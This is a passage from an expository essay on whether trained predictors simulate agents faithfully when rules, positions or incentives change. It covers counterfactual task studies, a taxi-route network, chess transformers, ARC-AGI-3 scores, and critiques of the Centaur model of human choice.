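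| Change | Example | Look-ahead predictor | Gap-filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | players write A and B instead of O and X | fills the gap | fills the gap |
| Starting position | the board begins with one mark from each player | fills the gap | fills the gap |
| Rule | three in a row loses | leaves it open | fills the gap |

New wording can still expose a cruder surrogate that reacts to the letter O, and a new starting position can expose one that memorized whole games. Only the new rule distinguishes these two predictors, but it doesn't show which of them is right, because a player with thirty years of habit may fill the gap before she remembers that the rule has changed.

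### Familiar tasks with one condition changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed one condition in each of 11 kinds of task to create what they called *counterfactual tasks*. The general method of solving each task stays the same, but the right answers change. In base nine, for example, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 35 + 28 makes 64 instead of 63.

The strongest model they tested was GPT-4, in a version from March 2023. These are some of its scores when the researchers asked it to reason step by step:

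| Task | Change | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | base nine instead of base ten | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | the rule for one attribute is reversed | 100% | 61% |
| Work out what a program does | lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
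| Judge whether a conclusion follows | premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

The model might have ignored the new instructions, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question about each change. GPT-4 could name the next number in base nine 90% of the time, and it always gave the right starting squares for the knights and bishops. But when it had to use those squares to judge an opening, it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A knight normally reaches f3 from g1 on the first move. With a bishop on g1, no knight can reach f3 on that move, and a model that had stored "knight to f3" as a good opening move would miss this.

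The chess task changes the starting position but not how the pieces move, while changing the number base or the SET rule changes how the task works. The logic task is closer to a change of wording. Wu and colleagues point out that a model could translate the odd premises into familiar ones, solve that problem, and translate the answer back. That may be why the score fell least there. They could forbid such shortcuts in a drawing task but found no good way to do so for logic.

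GPT-4's addition scores don't fit a model that had only stored answers. GPT-4 did better in base eight (60.2%) and base sixteen (74.0%), which programmers use, than in base nine (38.6%), so familiarity mattered. But 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its base-nine score to 88.4%, a larger gain than a fixed table of base-ten sums could produce. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

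A fall in accuracy also doesn't show that a model continued its old behaviour. On 35 + 28 in base nine, a predictor that stored rule and response together should write 63, the base-ten answer, while one that follows the new rule but forgets to carry should write 54. An accuracy score counts both as wrong, so a tester looking for a surrogate has to record which wrong answer the model gave.

### A taxi that has to turn the wrong way

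In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a start, a destination and the turns between them. The starts and destinations came from records of taxi rides, but the researchers generated the turns themselves. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

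The networks produced valid routes on 96% to 99% of ordinary trips between new pairs of places. The network trained on shortest routes usually found the shortest one. The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, while keeping the destination reachable.

| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
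|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

A detour changes the taxi's position but not the rules, since the streets and the destination stay the same. The result is still relevant to simulation because the shortest-route network's target agent is an algorithm that would compute a new shortest route from any intersection and score 100% in every row. The network had all the information the algorithm needs, so the sharp drop in its score is good evidence that it does not run the algorithm again at each turn.

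Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks had recovered the city's map by reconstructing the streets implied by the random-walk network's routes. The reconstruction included impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the map.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and disagreed. They found a pattern of internal activity for each intersection. From these patterns they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. To check that the network uses the patterns, they inserted the pattern for a different intersection, one move from the taxi's destination. In 93% of 200 sampled cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from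 that intersection. Inserting the pattern for a random intersection produced that move only 8% of the time.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that this network has a good map but loses track of where the taxi is on it. Forced detours leave the taxi far from its destination after many moves, which hardly ever happens in training, and the signal for its position weakens. Because the patterns for different intersections overlap, the pattern for the wrong intersection can then dominate, and the network makes a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. When they kept strengthening the correct signal, the success rate in their detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, although more than a quarter of the trips still failed.

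By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in one of the networks trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the other. They may have missed a map in a form they didn't look for, but the evidence for such a map is weak. Forced detours made all three networks fail, but probably for different reasons. The share of valid routes therefore can't be used to determine whether a network lacks a map or has one but loses track of its position.

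### Chess from a shuffled start

In chess, the same network can be tested on both altered starting positions and altered goals. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network on over 500 million positions to choose the move that Stockfish would choose. Because the target agent, Stockfish, is a program, the researchers could run it on any new position to see which move it would choose.

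The tests used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before the game starts, and extreme boards with up to 15 white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| New positions from ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network still moves the pieces correctly on boards unlike any in its training data, but its moves mostly stop matching Stockfish's. Its ability to move pieces correctly seems at least partly separate from how it chooses among legal moves, and only the first carries over well.

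The fall to 22.7% probably exaggerates the loss. At the start of a game, many moves are about equally good, and Stockfish doesn't always choose the same one. The target also changed slightly, from Stockfish 16 with 0.05 seconds per legal move in training to Stockfish 17 searching 20 half-moves deep in the test. To interpret the figure, a tester would need to know how often those two setups agree on the same boards.

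Whole games avoid part of this problem, since any good move helps. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at ordinary chess. It came fifth at Chess960, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves of those games for both sides.

The network came last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. As Black, it won 76 of 250 games. The network's only input is the board, so it was never given the new goal, whereas its opponents were versions of a program with the Horde rules built in. Its losses are therefore weak evidence that it couldn't use a new goal.

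On Lichess, where it played both people and programs, the network rated above 48.5% of players at ordinary chess and 42.9% at Chess960. Its performance dropped much less there than it did against Stockfish. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also play worse from a shuffled starting position, because they rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches as usual. They didn't test this and couldn't control who played the network. If they are right, a network that learned from Stockfish responds to a shuffled start more like a person than like Stockfish.

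### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

Evidence that models fail on unfamiliar rules can quickly go out of date. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs reasoning tests. Each game has at least six levels, played on a grid of coloured cells with a handful of possible actions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal without instructions. The games contain no words or familiar symbols, and players score higher by using fewer actions.

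The designers had reason to worry that models would rely on material from their training data. On an earlier ARC test, which writes colours as numbers, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number although the prompt hadn't said which number stood for which colour. For the new test, the designers required every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set.

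Scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026), the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

| Date | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
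| March 2026 | best AI systems at launch | official launch testing | below 1% |
| by July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% with 7.8%. News reports widely used 99.9% for Astra, but that score came from a different harness than Sol's. The fair comparison still shows about an eightfold rise, so the March scores did not hold as a limit on such models for even six months.

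Some of the early failure came from the test conditions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported on a harness that kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six with those settings. A model that loses its reasoning between turns can look unable to learn a rule.

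Astra's notes suggest it represents rules separately from its plans. ARC Prize describes a compact notation the model invented during play, with entries for where objects are, how they interact and which actions to take next. In the Standard harness, the model relies on such notes to carry what it has learned from one turn to the next.

Astra's score is excellent by ARC Prize's standard, but none of these results measure whether Astra plays like a person. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before launch and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A faithful simulation of a typical player would take as many actions as the player does, including the wasted ones, so Astra would be a poor predictor of what people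 do in these games.

### People falter too

Most tests of altered rules give credit for the right answer. A wrong answer also counts against simulation when the target agent always adapts perfectly, as the route-finding algorithm does, but people often don't adapt perfectly.

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same formula solved several problems in a row. Luchins then gave them jars holding 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The formula gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives 25. Many people who had practised the formula failed to find the simpler solution, although most people who hadn't practised it solved the problem easily.

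A predictor that searched through combinations of jars would immediately answer 28 − 3. A faithful simulation of a practised person should often miss this answer, because the person may keep using the old rule. A confident correct answer on this problem therefore counts against fidelity.

Chess experts also depend on familiar patterns. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the board. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master did no better than the beginner.

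Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments in 1996 and found that stronger players usually keep a small advantage in remembering random boards. Textbooks often repeat Chase and Simon's earlier result as if expertise gave no advantage on such boards, but that study tested only three people. Gobet and Simon attribute the advantage to experts knowing more of the familiar groups of pieces that appear by chance even on a random board. In another study that year, they found that players remember positions less well after a mirror reflection, which hardly affects the logic of the game. These experiments measured memory, not choice of moves, but they suggest that a simulation of a master should lose much more of its ability on a scrambled board than a simulation of a beginner, though not quite all of it.

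Experts can also hold on to an old idea while they believe they are looking for a new one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position with a well-known winning pattern and a quicker, less familiar win. Players who had spotted the pattern said they were searching for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the familiar pattern.

Only a test that gives the altered task to both people and models can show whether they struggle in the same way, and such tests have given mixed results. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) used puzzles that ask how to continue a change in a string of letters, and shuffled the alphabet. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models did worse because they had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. They found that GPT-4 could solve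 the shuffled puzzles when it could write and run code. This answers the claim that the model can't reason by analogy, but it doesn't make the model a better simulation of people, who did well without running code.

Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found a closer match between language models and people when they gave both logical problems whose content either agreed or clashed with common sense. People tend to accept invalid arguments with true conclusions, such as "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." The models made the same kind of mistake, and their confidence was related to how long people took to answer. GPT-4's drop on Wu and colleagues' rewritten premises may therefore partly reflect a bias that people share. But a shared bias doesn't establish that models and people reason through the same steps, since a model could prefer believable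 conclusions just because they are common in text.

Wu and colleagues collected no human answers. They suggest that people may do worse on altered tasks when time is short but could adapt given enough time to reason and revise. That seems plausible for base-nine addition. If so, what a person would do depends on the time limit and the amount of practice, and the tester has to specify both.

Suppose that when people in a hurry add 35 + 28 in base nine, 60% give the base-ten answer, 63, 30% give the correct answer, 64, and 10% give something else. A predictor that assigns a probability of 0.97 to 64, 0.01 to 63 and 0.02 to everything else looks nearly perfect on a test of arithmetic. Its average negative log-likelihood on these people's answers, counting all the other answers as one, is about 3.2, where lower is better. A predictor that matches the three human frequencies scores 0.9, although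 its most probable answer is wrong. A tester without answers from people who faced the altered rule would rank the two predictors in the wrong order. Some tests that altered Centaur's instructions also lacked such answers.

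## Does the Centaur model of human choice follow the task or the pattern of past answers?

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents it as able to predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Critics soon asked whether Centaur works out what a person would do in the task or mostly continues the pattern of that person's earlier answers.

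Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 experiments. The collection, called Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript gives one participant's instructions and then narrates the session trial by trial (you press B and get 0 points, you press B again and get 1 point, and so on). The researchers trained Centaur to predict only the participants' responses, not the rest of the text. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained a set of new ones 0.15% as large.

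When Centaur predicts a choice, its input therefore contains the task and everything the person has done so far in the session. A predictor could use the instructions and payoffs to infer what the person is likely to want. It could also ignore them and predict B because the person has pressed B five times in a row. The second method can score well too, because people often repeat their choices.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, where lower is better, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for process models from the psychology literature. A predictor would score 0.44 if it gave every choice people made a probability of 64%, and 0.56 if it gave each a probability of 57%. Centaur beat the process models in all but one of the experiments that had one for comparison.

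The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Each process model had a single set of parameters for all participants, although researchers typically fit such models to each person, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur can detect from a participant's earlier choices that she is unusually cautious, while a process model with shared parameters can't.

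### How new were the new experiments?

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. For each one, they took the process model's parameters from the most similar training experiment, so that neither model had been fitted to the new data.

| New experiment | Closest training material | Centaur | Llama | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task about magic carpets | the same task about spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
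| Three-armed bandit | bandits with two options, and with more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | probabilistic and causal reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tasks differ in how many answers are possible and how predictable people are.

In the spaceship version of the two-step task, a participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other. She then picks one of two aliens there, each with a chance of giving her treasure that drifts slowly over the session. The magic-carpet version tells a different story but keeps the same structure, so only the wording changes.

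In a bandit task, people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Adding a third option changes the structure of the problem, though Psych-101 already included bandit tasks with fewer and more than three options. The process model scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from guessing among three options. But its parameters came from a two-option task, so much of the gap between it and Centaur may reflect how poorly they transferred, and a process model fitted to the new data might have come much closer. The gap between Centaur and Llama is better evidence that Centaur's extra training carried over to the new task.

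The logic questions, based on a law-school admission test, were the most distant from Psych-101, because the researchers had excluded all studies of logical reasoning from it. Centaur couldn't be compared with a process model on these questions, because nobody could say how one fitted to the other experiments should answer them. The questions weren't necessarily new to Llama, though. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta has not disclosed exactly what text Llama learned from. Binz and colleagues looked for signs that Llama had memorized material and found none, but they describe this check as covering the experiments in Psych-101.

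Centaur clearly predicted people's choices better than Llama did in five of six more new experiments, which included moral dilemmas and economic games. In the sixth, a long sequence of decisions, the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.14).

These results rule out a model that only memorized the training experiments. They are weaker evidence against a model that follows patterns of past answers, because the transcripts of the new experiments also contained each person's earlier choices. The story, the number of options and the subject changed, but the habit of repeating a choice, or of switching after a loss, could carry over to all the new experiments.

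Some evidence suggests that Centaur learned more than such habits. The researchers trained a smaller version, Minitaur, in the same way from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Minitaur predicted people well in experiments close to its training data but less reliably in new ones. If Centaur's success came from learning that people repeat themselves, Minitaur's weakness would be hard to explain, because a small model could easily learn that rule and apply it anywhere.

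### What earlier choices give away

Binz and colleagues themselves tested the role of earlier choices in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between less money now and more later. For each, they estimated a *noise ceiling*, the best score one could expect from a predictor that looks at each problem separately, given how inconsistent people are. Centaur did substantially better than the ceiling, which was possible only by using patterns across the session. When the researchers gave it each problem alone, its predictions were about as good as the process models', so its whole advantage over them in these two experiments came from the rest of the transcript.

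Xie and Zhu reach a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, using controlled tests that separated the task from the history of choices. Centaur beat the process models even when the task was removed from its input. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the history was removed. Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage to dependencies between successive choices, and call this a possible shortcut that is insensitive to the task.

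A model can use the history and still simulate a person faithfully. People repeat themselves, and a faithful simulation should repeat itself as often as they do. Earlier choices also reveal a person's tastes. Suppose Ana has preferred a sure 3 points to an 80% chance of 4 points six times in a row. A predictor that continues patterns predicts that she will take the sure option again, and so does one that infers she dislikes risk and evaluates the next gamble as she would.

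The two predictors should give different answers if the sure option drops to 1 point. The gamble is still worth 3.2 points on average, so the second should now predict that Ana will gamble, unless she is extremely cautious, while the first still predicts the sure option. Many cases like this could show which kind of predictor Centaur is. Removing the task or the history shows only how much less accurate Centaur is without it.

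Binz and colleagues report something close to such a case, although they were using Centaur for another purpose. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions beat this rule's by the most. In all ten, the person had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was endorsed by a more reliable expert.

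Centaur probably could not have predicted those choices from key presses alone, without using the ratings. The researchers replaced the rule with a weighted mixture of counting the ratings and trusting the better experts. On a measure where lower is better, the mixture scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the original rule 181.7. The mixture takes only the ratings as input, not the order of past choices, although the researchers did fit it to each participant. So in this experiment Centaur seems to use the content of the task, even if it gains more from past choices elsewhere.

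### The instruction to press J

Liu and Ding (2025) posed a more dramatic challenge in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They changed Centaur's input in three ways on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In the first version, they removed the instructions but kept the narrated session. In the second, they removed everything except the series of choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, whatever came before or after, and said that "this rule takes precedence over all others."

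Live Science and Neuroscience News both misreported the new instruction as "Please choose option A". Live Science also wrote that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers, but Liu and Ding measured how well it predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct.

| Centaur's input | Against process models | Against Centaur with the original input |
|---|---|---|
| Session without instructions | better on all four tasks | worse on all four |
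| Session with the order to output J | better on all four tasks | worse on all four |
| Choices only | better on two of four tasks | worse on all four |

Centaur also beat Llama on two of the four tasks without instructions, or with the instruction to output J. The drop from the original input was statistically significant in all twelve comparisons.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. They argue that a model that understood the task would perform at chance without the instructions and would always answer J when told to. Neither expectation holds for a model built to predict people's choices.

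In their example of the gardening task, people learn which trees to plant in which garden. With the instructions removed, the transcript still describes each tree, the garden, the key the person pressed, the points she got, and the points she would have got by planting a tree she rejected. Anyone reading this could soon work out the game, so a good score without the instructions is not evidence that Centaur is using a shortcut.

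The instruction to output J came with the same transcripts, in which the participants had not pressed J every time. Suppose someone presses J on half the trials. A predictor that followed the instruction and gave J a probability of 0.99 each time would have an average negative log-likelihood of 2.31, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing. After a few trials, a sensible reader would decide that the participant isn't following the instruction and predict her choices from her behaviour. Centaur continued to predict people well, which is what its training rewarded.

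It is also unclear whom the order addresses. In Psych-101, "you" is the participant. An order to output a character on seeing a certain token makes sense for a language model, but a person in the gardening task wouldn't see tokens or output characters. Liu and Ding didn't test people under the altered instruction, so there are no human answers to compare with Centaur's. If people had been told to press J and had obeyed, a faithful simulation should press J too, but we can't tell from the existing data whether Centaur would.

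A better test could use Centaur's prediction for the first choice, before any behaviour contradicts the instruction. Alternatively, the tester could have Centaur generate the whole session, so that every earlier choice in its input was its own. In either case, the tester would compare Centaur's choices with those of people given the same instruction, worded for humans.

The version with only the choices is more informative. Given just a series of letters, Centaur still beat the process models on two tasks, although those models had the payoffs and the other information they needed. This supports Xie and Zhu, and it also means that beating these process models is weak evidence that a model has captured human thinking. But Liu and Ding chose the four tasks where Centaur's lead was largest, and the history of choices may help less on other tasks.

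The significant drop in every version counts against the strongest form of the criticism, because a model that ignored the instructions would have predicted just as well without them. Liu and Ding accept that Centaur is sensitive to context. They suggest that the original input may resemble its training data, which would improve its predictions even if it understood none of the text. They also say that their results don't discredit the approach of training language models on human choices.

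In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur with both simple changes to experiments and absurd instructions, and report that its behaviour became "wildly implausible". They attribute this to Centaur lacking the basic limits of human thinking. Some of these tests need no new human data. Ordinary people cannot repeat 200 digits after hearing them once, so a model that did so would clearly be wrong about people. It is much less obvious how people would respond to an absurd instruction, since they might laugh, obey, or ask whether there has been a mistake.

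### When Centaur generates the whole session

In the tests so far, Centaur predicted one choice at a time from a real person's history. In three experiments, Binz and colleagues instead fed Centaur's own choices back into its input, which they considered a much stronger test.

The first was the horizon task, a two-armed bandit that measures how people explore. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. A statistical test showed that the averages were within 3 points of each other, but 3 points is about the standard deviation among people (2.9), so the test could have been passed even with a fairly large difference. Centaur also tried uncertain options about as much as people did.

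In the second task, the two-step task, a spaceship sometimes flies to its less usual planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who just repeats what worked will then take the same spaceship again, while someone who plans will take the other one, because it flies to that planet more often. Some people mostly repeat, some mostly plan and some mix the two, and Centaur's simulated sessions showed the same spread. This is the best of the three results, because nothing would lead a model that only continued runs of key presses to switch spaceships after a success.

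The third experiment was a game in which people predict another player's moves. People are better at this when the other player is human than when it is an artificial agent with similar statistics. In the participant's role, Centaur correctly predicted the moves of human players 64% of the time and those of artificial players 35% of the time.

Namazova and colleagues ran similar tests and got much worse results. They use a simple example to explain why good prediction doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose slot machine B pays off more often for 50 trials, then machine C does, and a person chooses B for the first 50 trials and C for the rest. A predictor that always gives the previous choice a 95% probability is badly wrong only once, at the switch. Including a 50% guess on the first trial, its average log loss is 0.09, an excellent score. But when it generates the choices itself, it switches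 at random about once every 20 trials, regardless of the rewards.

In Namazova and colleagues' version of this reversal task, Centaur was better than Llama at predicting choices but worse at reversing its own. In some runs it never changed machines after the payoffs switched, and in others it seemed to alternate at random. Llama's behaviour had looked more like a normal reversal, so the extra training may have taught Centaur to rely more on previous choices. However, the researchers generated the data with a process model that updates the value of each machine after every reward, not with human participants. It is well established that people and animals also reverse within several trials, so a run that never reverses is a clear failure, but the prediction scores measure how well each model predicted another program.

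In the horizon task, participants follow instructions for four choices and then make either one or six free choices. People with six free choices explore more at first, because they can use what they learn, and then settle on the better slot machine. Centaur predicted the human choices about as well as a process model did. But when it made its own choices, it showed neither the extra exploration nor a similar improvement over the six trials.

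This seems to contradict the first result from Binz and colleagues, possibly because the two groups measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often the choice was the best one at each point. Two players can earn similar totals with quite different sequences of choices. Neither group has explained why the model matches people on one measure of exploration but not the other.

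The last task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was new to Centaur. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, and have to discover the right rule from feedback. The rule changes without warning, and people sometimes keep using an old rule or lose track of the right one. Centaur made many more mistakes of both types than people did. A process model built for the task also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, although it had the advantage of being fitted to data from the task.

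Missing information can't explain these failures, because Centaur's input included all the rewards and feedback that the participants saw. Small errors can still add up over a session, but a participant who makes a bad choice gets feedback and recovers, and a faithful simulation should too. These results are the strongest evidence against Centaur as a simulation, because the failures are in the behaviour the tasks were designed to measure.

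### Brain scans and response times

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task, recording Centaur's activity as it processed the same sessions. For each person and each brain region, they fitted a linear formula on two blocks of scans to predict brain activity from Centaur's activity, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did at every layer they compared, with a peak correlation of about 0.37. Centaur's extra training had used no brain data, so they conclude that learning to predict choices brought its internal activity closer to people's.

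Better prediction of choices could produce this result without any shared steps. The most accurate predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the keys with their right hands. Binz and colleagues say that Centaur's success at predicting choices may explain this. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, extend the point to the whole analysis, arguing that a brain and a model that deal with the same task will both carry information about it, whatever procedures they use.

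In a second set of scans, from five people reading 1,000 sentences, Centaur's average advantage over Llama was only 0.007 in correlation. The difference was barely significant across all layers together and not significant in any single layer. This is weak evidence that the extra training brought Centaur closer to human brain activity in general, though the researchers mainly wanted to check that the training did no harm.

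Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that such correlations are easy to get. They gave ordinary language models a description of the two-step task and an example of activity levels in 14 brain regions, then asked for the levels at each decision. The answers correlated with real scans at up to 0.93. But Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the models had seen a typical pattern and could have just repeated it. Their correlation also measures similarity across regions at one moment, while Binz and colleagues predicted each region's activity separately, so the comparison does little to weaken the original result.

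Pylyshyn proposed response times as a test of whether two systems go through the same steps. According to Hick's law, people take longer to choose when they are less certain what to choose. Binz and colleagues calculated Centaur's uncertainty from its predicted probabilities and used it in a statistical model of nearly 4 million human response times. The statistical model explained 87% of the variation, compared with 75% when it used Llama's probabilities and 77% when it used those of the process models.

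Da Pelo and colleagues object that this repeats the result about choices in another form. If Centaur's probabilities match how people's choices vary, its uncertainty will match theirs too, and Hick's law predicts response times from uncertainty. Pylyshyn's test concerns the *model's* own processing time, which can't provide evidence here because Centaur processes easy and hard choices through the same layers.

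### Taking part or reading about it

Some critics doubt that Centaur does the experiments at all. Orr and colleagues point out that people and Centaur received different versions. In one experiment in Psych-101, people saw colours on a screen and had to press a key quickly for one colour and do nothing for the other. Centaur read sentences saying which colour had appeared. Nobody has given people the text versions, so it is unknown whether people would respond the same way to both. The difference matters most for tasks that depend on speed or sight, and less for a choice between two lotteries, which people also read as text.

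Their broader complaint is that Centaur could fit almost any data with a regular pattern. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one. If Centaur's predictions failed, it would be unclear which idea about the mind was wrong. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, like people, does badly at predicting artificial players, but this doesn't rule out that the same training could have produced a model with the opposite weakness.

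Orr and colleagues also say that the model is 14 million times larger than its data. Their own figures, 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each and 10 million choices of at most 5 bits each, give a ratio of about 22,000. Binz and colleagues trained only the added parameters, about ten per choice. The model is still very flexible, but its success with new participants shows that it didn't just store the data.

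A year later, in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argued that Centaur has only ever had one task. They imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, that can perfectly describe any task, including the procedure the agent uses to carry it out. The demon compares all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments and finds no difference between the tasks, because in each one Centaur reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how it continues.

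That is a good description of what Centaur does, and it explains the result with the letter J, because an order that the participant in the story plainly ignores is just an odd sentence in the text. But the argument depends on describing Centaur's procedure as a single pass through the network. At a similarly coarse level, a person in any of these experiments takes in signals and presses a key, so the demon would have to count all the human tasks as one too. Centaur might still use different procedures for bandits and lotteries within that single pass, much as one computer can run many programs. The dispute is about whether it does, and the demon's description leaves that out.

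Da Pelo and colleagues tried to measure the difference between matching human behaviour and sharing its causes. They list four requirements for doing the two-step task as people do and find that Centaur meets only one, keeping earlier events available until the outcome. In their view, it doesn't update its estimates after each reward, doesn't work out a spaceship's value from where it tends to fly, and lacks the human limit of three or four items in working memory. Their claim about memory is convincing, since Centaur's input can hold a whole session. They base the other two claims on the network's design, because its parameters stay fixed during a session. But a network can still keep a running estimate in its internal activity, as the taxi network did with its position. Da Pelo and colleagues did not look for one in Centaur.

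Da Pelo and colleagues also ran five general language models on the task without training them on human choices. These models could look up a file that said which aliens would hand over treasure on the current trial, which no participant knew. With this file, they scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's published 0.51 (lower is better). When the researchers removed this information, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, and guessing scores 0.69. Centaur's advantage over general models on this task therefore remains largely intact.

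Binz and colleagues don't seem to have published a detailed reply to these critics, though Binz gave Namazova and colleagues advice on evaluating the model. According to Orr and colleagues, Binz and colleagues called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in an early version of their paper, then softened the claim in the published version. In the published version, they also say that how Centaur represents knowledge and processes information still needs closer study.

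## Do new incentives expose a surrogate?

Testers can also keep a task and its rules the same but change what people stand to gain or lose, as governments do when they change a tax or a fine. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that a pattern fitted to people's behaviour under one policy can fail when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response, an argument now known as the *Lucas critique*.

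### Riding without a ticket

Suppose a tram ticket costs 3 euros and the fine for travelling without one is 100 euros. A traveller knows the chance of inspection on each line. She buys a ticket when the expected fine (the chance of inspection multiplied by the fine) is more than 3 euros. With a 100-euro fine, she buys one whenever the chance of inspection is above 3%.

A faithful simulation multiplies the chance of inspection by the fine and compares the result with the ticket price. A surrogate trained on the same trips could instead learn the rule "buys when the chance of inspection is above 3%". The two predictors agree on every training trip because the fine was always 100 euros.

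If the tram company halves the fine, the traveller's threshold rises to 3/50, or 6%. The surrogate still predicts that she will buy a ticket on lines where the chance is between 3% and 6%, and it is wrong on all of them.

| Ticket | Fine | Traveller's threshold | Surrogate's threshold | Where the surrogate is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 euros | 100 euros | 3% | 3% | nowhere |
| 3 euros | 50 euros | 6% | 3% | 3% to 6% |
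| 3 euros | 300 euros | 1% | 3% | 1% to 3% |
| 1.50 euros | 50 euros | 3% | 3% | nowhere |

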